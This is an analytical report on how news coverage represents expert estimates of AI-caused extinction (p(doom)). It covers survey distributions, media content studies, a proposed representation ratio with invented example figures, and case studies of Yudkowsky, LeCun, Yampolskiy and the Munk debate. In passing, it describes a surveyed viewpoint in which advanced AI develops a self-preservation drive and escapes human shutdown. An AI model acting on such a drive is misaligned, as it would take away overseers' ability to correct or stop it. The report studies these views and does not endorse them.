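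The logarithmic scale can also mislead because it cannot show zero, and seven participants answered zero. A chart that plots those answers as 1 in a quadrillion, for example, will have a small second peak at the far left, whose position depends entirely on the number chosen to stand for zero.

The AI experts' answers for 2100 were less scattered. Apart from two much lower answers, they lay fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale from 0.1 percent to near-certainty. Because that range covers three tenfold increases, an exactly even spread would put a third of the answers between 0.1 and 1 percent, a third between 1 and 10 percent, and a third above 10 percent. The median would be about 3.2 percent, close to the actual 3 percent, and only 1 or 2 percent of the answers would be near-certain figures.

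On an ordinary scale, the same evenly spread answers form a single cluster near zero with a long tail to the right. Neither scale shows a second peak near 100 percent. In reply to a reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament's analysts called the superforecasters' answers for 2030 "decidedly un-Gaussian", meaning they don't form a symmetrical bell curve. They added that their charts stop a little above the 95th percentile, so a few very high answers may be missing.

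Those missing answers are too few to form a second camp. Among all experts and superforecasters who gave a probability above zero for extinction by 2100, 5 percent answered below about 1 in a million and 5 percent answered above 37 percent. Near-certain figures therefore made up at most about 5 percent of the answers, and probably less.

### From under 1 percent to 25 percent

People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In a February 2026 survey, people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent.

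Nobody in this group gave a near-zero figure. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half were between 14 and 50 percent. Nine of the 59 answers were 70 percent or more, so at most 15 percent were near-certain. Yampolskiy's figure would be unusual even in a group this worried.

The most common answers were between 20 and 29 percent, with a second, smaller cluster at 50 percent and above. This is one of the few hints of two peaks in the panels, but the two groups are worried people and very worried people. The second cluster may also come partly from people favoring round numbers, since 50 percent is a natural answer for someone who feels unable to give an estimate.

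The organisers acknowledged that most people who work on existential risk already think it deserves their attention. A critic complained that the invitations favoured one school of thought within the field. Several respondents said that disempowerment is hard to define. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes a broader group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in 2025 to track forecasts over several years. The panel began with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included questions about catastrophe.

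The panel's members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for two scenarios rather than a single p(doom). If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median was 10 percent. A typical expert's overall estimate probably lies between 2 and 10 percent, depending on how likely they consider these scenarios and anything in between.

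| Panel | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| 655 AI researchers (ESPAI), 2023 | Extinction-level outcome from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
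| 59 leaders in AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The medians for extinction or a comparable outcome run from 0.38 to 25 percent, a factor of about 66. Only the groups in the first two rows answered the same question in the same months, so the eightfold gap between them must come from who answered. ESPAI's respondents and the safety leaders answered similar questions, so most of the fivefold gap between them probably also comes from who answered, although AI advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

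Changing the event being forecast can change the numbers just as much. In the panel's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, used a threshold of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Those experts gave 18 of 24 areas of risk more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that threshold within five years if progress continued as usual. An expert could agree with all of these figures and still have a p(doom) below 1 percent. A headline that reports a high chance of an AI "catastrophe" may therefore have little to do with extinction.

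### Field's two viewpoints

Field (2025) makes the most direct argument for two camps in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field begins with Yampolskiy's 99 percent and LeCun's near-zero estimate and tries to explain why experts differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

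Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found that people who thought catastrophic risks were overstated were also more likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that humans could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" viewpoint. People with the "uncontrollable agent" viewpoint expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

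Correlated answers do not by themselves show that people form two groups. Suppose five respondents rate two of the "tool" statements and answer 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 3, 4 and 4, and 5 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but the respondents are spread evenly across the scale.

The correlations in Field's survey were far from perfect. The paper's main chart connects any two beliefs with a correlation of 0.25 or more. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other.

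Many respondents must also have combined beliefs from both viewpoints. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated could reasonably do so.

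The standard deviation also shows how divided respondents were. If half choose 1 and half choose 5, the mean is 3 and every answer is 2 points away from it, so the standard deviation is 2. If the answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the squared distances from the mean average 2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Field reports a standard deviation of 1.19 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and between 1.03 and 1.32 across all nine statements. Respondents were therefore less divided on every statement than they would have been with an even spread.

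That rules out a split between the two ends of the scale, but not a milder one. The last two rows of this table show invented groups of 100 people with exactly the same standard deviation:

| Pattern | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect split | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Even spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.41 |
| One peak in the middle | 12 | 23 | 30 | 23 | 12 | 1.19 |
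| Two mild peaks | 9 | 35 | 12 | 35 | 9 | 1.19 |

Field's respondents could have resembled either group. If they resembled the last one, most held mild opinions on one side or the other. The reported mean of 3.13 and standard deviation of 1.19 imply that at most about 36 percent chose either of the "strongly" options. The average squared distance from the midpoint of 3 is 1.19² + 0.13², or about 1.43, and an answer of 1 or 5 has a squared distance of 4, so the share of such answers can't exceed 1.43 / 4. At least 64 percent of respondents chose one of the three answers in between.

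The largest difference was between professions. On the same statement, the mean was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The safety researchers clearly disagreed that the risks are overstated, but there were at most about ten of them, and most had taken part in the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. The academics and industry staff were close to the middle of the scale, so describing them as a camp opposed to the safety researchers would exaggerate their scepticism.

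Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random, and found that reading it hardly changed their opinions. Field takes this as evidence of two robust worldviews. But a few minutes of reading may be just as unlikely to change moderate opinions, and the tournament's participants barely changed their minds even after months.

### Groups with different medians

The panel results best fit several overlapping groups with different medians and a wide spread of answers within each. On an ordinary scale, estimates from superforecasters and AI researchers cluster at the low end, with a long tail towards high numbers. Estimates from AI safety leaders centre on about 25 percent, also with a long tail. No panel has one peak near zero and another near 100 percent, though some groups may have milder peaks.

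The groups do not follow professional lines very closely either. In the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, researchers made 408 comparisons between the AI forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 20. The questions were about AI progress, so the professions may differ more on extinction. Whether someone works on AI safety seems to matter more than whether they are a computer scientist or an economist, probably in part because worried people choose safety work.

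Near-certain figures would be uncommon even if safety leaders had far more weight than their numbers justify. Suppose a panel drew equally from the tournament, ESPAI and the 2026 summit. The upper limits on near-certain figures in those groups are about 5, 9 and 15 percent, so at most about 10 percent of the panel could have given one.

The objection is therefore half right. A moderate overall median does hide a persistent disagreement between groups, and a reporter who interviewed one person from each side could describe it fairly. On these figures, a typical pair would be a superforecaster at about 0.4 percent and an AI safety leader at about 25 percent. Their estimates would differ by a factor of more than 60, but even the more worried of the two would think that humanity will probably be all right.

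## Systematic counts of what the news reports

Researchers have often counted the topics, tone and sources of AI news. None appears to have recorded the probabilities that stories quote or measured whether coverage overrepresents near-certain and near-zero figures. The counts show how much attention extinction risk gets, how alarming the coverage is and whom reporters quote, which all affect how plausible it is that coverage overrepresents those figures.

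### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest count that gives extinction its own category, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and kept those from national news outlets. They couldn't retrieve about three-quarters of these articles because of paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 from 27 countries.

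The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find articles that described a negative effect of AI and to summarise each effect. The model found 16,312 such articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest using the same definitions.

Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles about harm, or about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 AI articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles about harm, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 9.1 percent of the articles about harm in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those in left-leaning ones.

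These figures are approximate, partly because the category also included wars that follow a loss of control over AI, which need not end in extinction. GPT-4o also made errors in sorting the summaries. For each category in the results, it found at least 70 percent of the summaries that researchers had placed there by hand, but in some categories more than a third of its matches were wrong. If it missed 30 percent of the existential risks and made no false matches, the true share would be about 10 percent (7.24 / 0.7). If it missed none but 40 percent of its matches were false, the share would be about 4 percent (7.24 × 0.6). In either case, extinction is a small part of the coverage of AI's harms.

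*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, published by the same team in July 2025, covers the same months and uses the same news database, so it is not independent evidence. The team compared 12,385 articles about AI's harms, published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and sorted the harms into seven categories from an existing catalogue of AI risks. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0 percent of the US articles. That category also includes ordinary faults such as chatbots with weak safeguards, so the 20 percent is not the share of articles about extinction.

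Mentions of extinction seem to have been even rarer in leading US newspapers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They chose articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph, and three graduate students coded each one on 40 variables. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

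For a master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release for words related to extinction, AI takeover and autonomous weapons, and found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers. Most mentioned the danger only in passing. The five varied articles that Horváthová read closely tended to introduce the risk by quoting an influential person and then move on. This brevity may matter more for the claim than the total amount of coverage, since a story that gives extinction one or two sentences has room for a number but hardly any for the range of expert opinion.

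### Measured articles and alarming headlines

Most of the studies of whole articles describe the articles' tone as cautious or positive. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 46 percent of articles emphasised AI's benefits and 37 percent its drawbacks. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 percent of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Predictions of catastrophe were a very minor part of the coverage, even in the Washington Post, the most critical of the three newspapers.

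The newest count suggests that coverage has become more negative but is still not dominated by doom. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 for CARMA, a media-monitoring company. The share of negative articles rose from 13 percent in 2025 to 28 percent, while the positive share fell from 57 to 47 percent. Sanchis calls the coverage of risks "generally moderate rather than alarmist", though more severe in Europe than elsewhere. "AI as an existential threat" was not among the top four of the 16 recurring narratives that CARMA tracked.

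A study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit covers the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, which is at least somewhat different from treating doom as certain or impossible. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The summary gives no frequencies for the themes it lists, so it shows only that existential fears had a regular place in these papers.

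Other studies found more alarm, especially in early 2023. Horváthová cites an analysis by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins of British headlines from the first five months of that year. The most common narrative was "impending danger", which they found in 37 percent of the headlines. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a Columbia University study from May 2023 that found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions in early coverage of generative AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT's release.

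These results conflict less than they seem to. Danger is a much wider category than extinction, and the 44.8 percent includes articles about deception, weapons and crime. Headlines also tend to be more dramatic than their articles, and the headline study covered the months around GPT-4's release. Alarm may have risen again since the latest count ended, because the surge of public interest in p(doom) that Axios described came in September 2026.

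An article's tone is a poor guide to the probabilities it reports. A headline about a 10 percent chance of human extinction is frightening, but 10 percent is a middle figure and close to what many researchers say. A calm article might quote only LeCun, who puts the risk near zero. Even a perfect count of alarming stories would therefore not show whether the probabilities in them were extreme.

### Whom reporters quote

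How often extreme estimates appear in the news depends partly on whom reporters quote, and the available counts suggest that they mostly quote people from companies. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined everyone the New York Times mentioned or quoted in a sample of articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from all other sectors, including universities, government and civil society. Barakat also found that the newspaper tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians.

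Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study in which 33 percent of the sources in British AI coverage came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. In Sanchis's 2026 count, chief executives and other senior managers made up 55 percent of the leading commentators, and academics 14 percent.

This reliance on companies may make extreme figures less common. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, accounted for about three-quarters of the attention Sanchis recorded for the ten most prominent AI executives. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), executives including these three have given estimates of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews. Those are middle figures, though higher than the survey median.

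The inference is weak, however, because Barakat and Sanchis counted voices across all kinds of AI news, most of which is about products, lawsuits, jobs and politics. Reporters may turn to different people when they write about extinction, and they often quote executives without mentioning their p(doom).

### What nobody has counted

Large-scale studies usually sort articles by theme or tone. One study cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, accelerationism (the view that AI should advance as fast as possible), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) uses headlines from European and American newspapers to build an index of "AI anxiety". Such measures could give the same score to a story that quotes a 5 percent chance of extinction and one that quotes 99 percent.

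Writers who need p(doom) figures tend to take them from lists of named people. *The Economics of p(doom)* relies on PauseAI's list, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) relies on Wikipedia's. These lists show who has given a number but not how often the news repeats it, because a figure gets one line whether it appeared once in an obscure interview or in hundreds of newspapers.

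The nearest thing to a count comes from podcasts. A developer built a tool to search 392 episodes of shows such as 80,000 Hours, AXRP and The Inside View, most of which focus on AI safety, and posted some of the p(doom) figures it turned up:

| Speaker | Figure in the tally |
|---|---|
| Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety | 90–99% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI | about 70% |
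| Scott Alexander, a blogger | about 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher | about 20% |
| Will MacAskill, a philosopher | 10–20% |
| Sundar Pichai, the head of Google | about 10% |

The developer initially presented 10 to 99 percent as the range of disagreement. A reader objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom) at all, are more likely to have high estimates. The developer agreed that the choice of shows favoured people who already took the problem seriously. Sceptics such as LeCun rarely appear on these shows, and when they do, they tend to dispute the premise instead of giving a number. The developer called this a gap and asked for episodes with guests whose estimates were below 5 percent.

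Even this sample contains only one near-certain figure out of six. It has no near-zero figures, but the choice of shows made those unlikely. Each number also needs checking. The tally lists Kokotajlo at about 20 percent, whereas the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists him at 70 percent. He may have given different answers at different times, or the tool may have attributed someone else's answer to him.

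### How researchers measured climate coverage

Research on news coverage of climate change shows that such counts are possible. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff drew a random sample of 636 articles about global warming published in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They sorted the relevant articles by how each treated human responsibility for the warming. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to it and that natural changes could explain it. Another 35 percent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6 percent presented only the human contribution, and a similar share emphasised doubts about it.

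Boykoff and Boykoff could call this balance a bias because scientific assessments had concluded that humans were contributing to the warming. Giving both views equal attention misrepresented the science. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about extinction risk. Their estimates vary widely, and a story that gives equal attention to 1 percent and 20 percent may represent them quite well. Counting "balanced" AI stories would therefore be a poor way to measure accuracy unless the count also recorded which positions the stories balanced.

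In a 2019 article in *Nature Communications*, Alexander Petersen, Emmanuel Vincent and Anthony Westerling compared how often 386 prominent climate contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles than the scientists. In mainstream outlets alone, the difference was about 1 percent.

A similar count could compare how often Yampolskiy, LeCun and researchers with typical views appear in the news. But Petersen and colleagues chose the contrarians for their public prominence and the scientists for their citations, which probably made some difference in visibility likely from the start. Comparing two famous people with ordinary AI researchers would make this problem worse. A measure of overrepresentation must also account for how many experts hold each view. Contrarians are a small minority of climate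 researchers, so even equal visibility for the two groups would have been far from proportional.

### A ratio for quoted estimates

A representation ratio would do this. For each band of estimates, it divides the band's share of the figures that the news quotes by its share of surveyed researchers:

representation ratio = share of quoted estimates in the band / share of surveyed researchers in the band

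A ratio of 1 means that a band appears as often in the news as among researchers, 2 means twice as often, and 0.5 means half as often.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a sample of news stories contains 200 quoted estimates, and that a survey shows how many researchers fall into each band:

| Band | Quoted estimates | Share of quotations | Share of researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
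| Near-certain (90% or more) | 50 | 25% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Middle (1% up to 90%) | 120 | 60% | 70% | 0.86 |
| Near-zero (below 1%) | 30 | 15% | 25% | 0.6 |

In this example, the news overrepresents near-certain figures by a factor of five and underrepresents near-zero ones. The study should report the bands separately, because combining the two extremes would hide this difference. Together they make up 40 percent of quotations and 30 percent of researchers' figures, a ratio of only 1.3.

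The ratio for near-certain figures is also sensitive to small changes in the survey result. If 2 percent of researchers were near-certain instead of 5 percent, the ratio would rise from 5 to 12.5. At 9 percent, the upper limit for ESPAI's first extinction question, it would fall to 2.8. Counting ESPAI's public, anonymised answers directly would settle the figures for researchers, and most of the new work would be on the news coverage.

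The ratio could also miss a distortion within the middle band. If all 120 middle figures in the example were between 50 and 80 percent, the ratio would still be 0.86, even though the coverage would badly misrepresent researchers' views. Dividing the band at 10 and 50 percent would reveal this.

### Choices that would change the answer

The same stories can produce very different ratios, depending on how researchers count them. This table shows the results of three other methods on the invented sample, and each method's assumptions are explained after the table.

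| Method | Near-certain | Middle | Near-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quoted estimate | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Statements without a number included | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Each person counted once | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Estimates weighted by readers | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose the stories also contain 60 flat dismissals of extinction risk and 20 flat predictions of doom, none of which gives a number. If the dismissals count as near-zero and the predictions as near-certain, the near-zero share rises to 90 out of 280, or 32 percent. The near-zero ratio increases from 0.6 to 1.3, so near-zero views go from underrepresented to overrepresented. Sceptics often reject the question instead of answering it, so leaving out their dismissals would make them seem rarer in the news than they are. But converting these statements into numbers could misstate people's views, so it is probably best to make numerical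 estimates the main result and report the other statements separately, applying the same rule to both sides.

**Repeat quotations.** A few people may account for most of the extreme figures. Suppose the 50 near-certain quotations come from 4 people, the 30 near-zero ones from 3, and the 120 middle ones from 33. Counting each of the 40 people once reduces the near-certain ratio from 5 to 2. Researchers can count every quotation to measure what readers encounter, or count each person once to measure how varied reporters' sources are. Copies of the same news-agency story raise a similar issue, because one reporter chose the quotations but the readers of a hundred newspapers may see them.

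Counts can also be weighted by audience size, since a national broadcaster reaches more people than a local website. Petersen and colleagues' results show how much the choice of outlets can matter. Suppose that each near-certain quotation reaches 200,000 readers on average, each near-zero one 100,000, and each middle one 50,000. Near-certain figures would then make up 10 million of 19 million readings, or 53 percent, and their ratio would be 10.5. Weighted counts are more relevant to what the public sees, but reliable readership figures for individual stories are hard to get. A sample that leaves out articles behind paywalls, as Allaham and colleagues' largely did, would also miss much of what subscribers read.

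**Choice of experts.** If the comparison group were the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, the near-certain ratio for the invented sample would be at least 1.7, because at most 15 percent of them were near-certain. The near-zero ratio would be undefined, because none of them gave a near-zero figure. If the comparison group were the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, the near-zero ratio would be at most 0.3, because at least half of them gave near-zero answers. The study should publish results for these groups as well as for AI researchers in general.

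The study would also need to record which event each estimate refers to and the date by which it is predicted to happen. Coders should follow written rules for this, and at least two people should code the same stories independently to show whether the rules produce consistent results. A language model could find the percentages, but people would need to check who gave each one and what that person meant by it.

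Even a well-measured ratio would not show how often stories pair the two extremes. The 50 near-certain and 30 near-zero quotations in the example could come from 80 separate stories or from far fewer that contain both. Coders would have to record which figures appear in the same story, and whether that story also quotes anyone whose estimate falls in between or includes a weight-of-evidence statement.

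Finally, near-certain figures could be overrepresented among quoted estimates but still appear in very few articles. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, about 2.8 percent of AI articles mentioned existential risks. If, hypothetically, a tenth of those quoted a single probability and a quarter of these probabilities were near-certain, only about 7 in every 10,000 AI articles would contain a near-certain figure. Most readers would rarely see one in ordinary news coverage, even if such figures were five times as common among quoted estimates as among researchers' own estimates.

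## News stories built on near-certain and near-zero figures, 2023 to 2025

Individual news stories show whose view comes first, who replies, and whether readers learn what other researchers think, but they cannot show how common extreme figures are.

### Predictions and dismissals without numbers

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was responding to an open letter in which more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought this was far too little, and wrote that everyone would die if development continued. He wanted governments to shut down large training runs internationally and to be willing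 to enforce the shutdown with airstrikes on data centres.

The essay flatly predicted doom but gave no probability of extinction. The prediction was conditional on companies and governments carrying on as they were.

Other outlets soon reported on the essay, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Business Insider summarised it as a call to "shut it all down". The Latin Times headline included the prediction that everyone on Earth will die, but not the condition attached to it. Both outlets introduced Yudkowsky as someone who thought the open letter did not go far enough. The first disagreement their readers saw was therefore among people worried about AI, between those who wanted a pause and a man who wanted a complete halt.

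In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained that prestigious outlets had started to publish the kind of scaremongering she expected from tabloids. She quoted LeCun, who compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion, and the writer Michael Shermer, who told Yudkowsky that people are far more likely to die from lightning strikes, bee stings or peanut allergies than from AI.

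Neither man gave a probability, though Shermer's comparison implies a very low one. He also compared risks that statisticians can measure with one that nobody can measure.

Weiss-Blatt thus criticized the coverage by setting one extreme against the other, much like the coverage often does. Only Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, clearly held a position between the two in her article. He doubted that robots would take over the world but worried that AI-generated misinformation would undermine democracy. He asked whether that made him a "doomer", and Weiss-Blatt decided it did not.

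LeCun's best-known dismissal came in June 2023, when he told the BBC at a Meta event in Paris that talk of AI as an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". Digital Trends used the milder "overblown" in its headline, *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, and quoted the full phrase in its first sentence.

Fortune (2023) covered LeCun's views on 15 June alongside a poll of chief executives. Fifty-eight percent of the executives said AI could never wipe out humanity and that they were "not worried". Others said it could do so within a decade, including 8 percent who said in as little as five years. Fortune also mentioned the open letter and Musk's warning that AI would hit people "like an asteroid".

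A poll like this can make mild disagreement look like a deep split. If 58 of 100 executives put the risk at zero and the other 42 put it at 5 percent, the first group would answer "never" and the second would say that AI has the potential to wipe out humanity. The poll would show a 58 to 42 split, although no two executives differed by more than 5 percentage points and the average estimate was 2.1 percent (0.42 × 5). The poll also surveyed business leaders, not researchers. Reporters who wanted to know how typical LeCun's view was could already consult ESPAI's 2022 round, which had a median of 5 percent.

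### A yes-or-no debate in Toronto

A week after the Fortune story, on 22 June, LeCun defended his position in a debate at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall. The event sold out, according to its organiser, Munk Debates (*Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

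The motion did not mention a probability, so a researcher with a p(doom) of 5 percent, near the survey median, could vote either way. They could vote for it because a 1 in 20 chance of extinction is plainly a threat, or against it if they took it to mean that AI will probably destroy humanity.

Grouping the debaters into teams also hid large differences between teammates. In July 2023 Bengio gave a middle figure of about 20 percent for the chance of a catastrophe. Tegmark's figure, published in April 2025, is above 90 percent, though he may have thought otherwise at the time of the debate. LeCun's is below 0.01 percent. On these numbers, Bengio was about 20 percentage points from LeCun, his opponent, and at least 70 from Tegmark, his partner.

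The audience voted before and after the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on an online forum, gives the opening vote as 67 percent for the motion and 33 percent against. Munk Debates (2023) put the change between the two votes at 3 percent of the audience, and the technology blog Global Nerdy put it at 4 percent. LeCun and Mitchell won because their side gained votes, although about 63 or 64 percent of the audience still supported the motion.

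Munk Debates reported that only 3 percent of the audience "changed their opinions", but the vote totals from before and after the debate show the net change, not how many people switched. If 10 percent of the audience switched to LeCun's side and 7 percent switched away from it, the net change would be 3 points even though 17 percent had changed their minds.

The votes are also easy to misread as a probability of extinction. The 67 percent is the share of ticket holders who agreed with a statement, and all of them might have put the risk at 5 percent. The headline that Munk Debates reproduced from the Canadian news site The Hub avoided this confusion by attributing the verdict to the "crowd".

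Before the debate, its host, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed each of the four speakers separately, and both Munk Debates and The Hub published the interviews. Listeners could therefore hear the speakers give the reasons for their positions without the pressure of a contest.

### The New York Times on p(doom)

On 6 December 2023 the New York Times ran an explainer by its technology columnist Kevin Roose, *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*. Its figures included 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about 15 percent from Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI the month before, gave 5 to 50 percent.

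These are all middle figures, so a prominent article about p(doom) did not need the usual two extremes. Roose also explained that people disagree about what counts as doom, and that quoting a p(doom) is partly a social signal that the speaker takes the risk seriously. But a company head and a regulator are not a representative sample of researchers, and neither are Yampolskiy and LeCun. A reader who took 15 percent as typical would have been using three times the survey median. That error is much smaller than guessing 50 percent from two extremes, but it shows that avoiding extreme figures is not enough to represent the field.

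### How Yampolskiy's figure reached the headlines

In March 2024 Musk told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. Business Insider asked Yampolskiy for a response, and he called Musk's estimate "a bit too conservative". Several outlets then based stories on the contrast between the two men's views.

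TechRadar published one such story on 7 April. Its headline gave Yampolskiy's view that AI will end humanity, followed by "but don't worry, Elon Musk disagrees". The article began with LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent, then gave Hinton's 10 percent, Bengio's 20 percent and Yampolskiy's 99.999999 percent. Three of the five people whose estimates appeared gave middle figures, so a reader of the whole article learned that some experts hold views in between.

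The article cited no survey, however, and it wrongly claimed that nobody else was "even close to being so optimistic" as LeCun. The software engineer Grady Booch had put his figure at about zero in December 2023, and some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given figures far below LeCun's.

Windows Central also paired Yampolskiy with Musk. International Business Times UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* went further by presenting Yampolskiy's opinion as fact in its headline, though the text attributed the view to him.

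In these stories, Musk was the reassuring voice, although his estimate is two to four times the researchers' median. Someone who read only that experts put the risk at either 20 percent or nearly 100 percent would overestimate the field's midpoint. The usual pairing of Yampolskiy and LeCun distorts the picture differently, because their estimates fall on opposite sides of typical opinion.

The figure spread again in June, after Yampolskiy spent more than two hours on computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. In his introduction, included in the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman says that engineers who build the leading AI systems usually put p(doom) at "around one to 20%". He thinks it is also important to talk to people who say 70, 80 or 90 percent. Fridman himself supplies Yampolskiy's figure, which he gives as "99.99 and many more nines".

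Fridman then asked Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy gave no number. He compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and said the question amounted to asking whether people could write the most complex software ever, get it free of bugs on the first attempt, and keep it that way for a century.

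He did say "99.9" later, but about software reliability. He explained that mathematical checks might make a piece of software 99.9 percent reliable but could never reach 100 percent. He argued that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually go wrong.

The arithmetic behind this argument shows why it leads to near-certainty. A hundred years contain about 3.16 billion seconds, so the system would make about 3.16 × 10¹⁸ decisions. Let p be the chance that any one decision causes a disaster, and assume that the decisions are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then approximately:

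1 − e^(−3.16 × 10¹⁸ × p)

The result is about 96 percent if p is 1 in 10¹⁸ and about 3 percent if p is 1 in 10²⁰. Both error rates are far too small to measure, yet one produces a near-certain figure and the other a figure below the survey median. The argument also assumes that one disaster is enough to end humanity. Fridman challenged that assumption, saying he expected AI to improve gradually, so that smaller accidents would give people time to build defences. Yampolskiy replied that developers discover what a system can do only after they have trained it, which may be too late.

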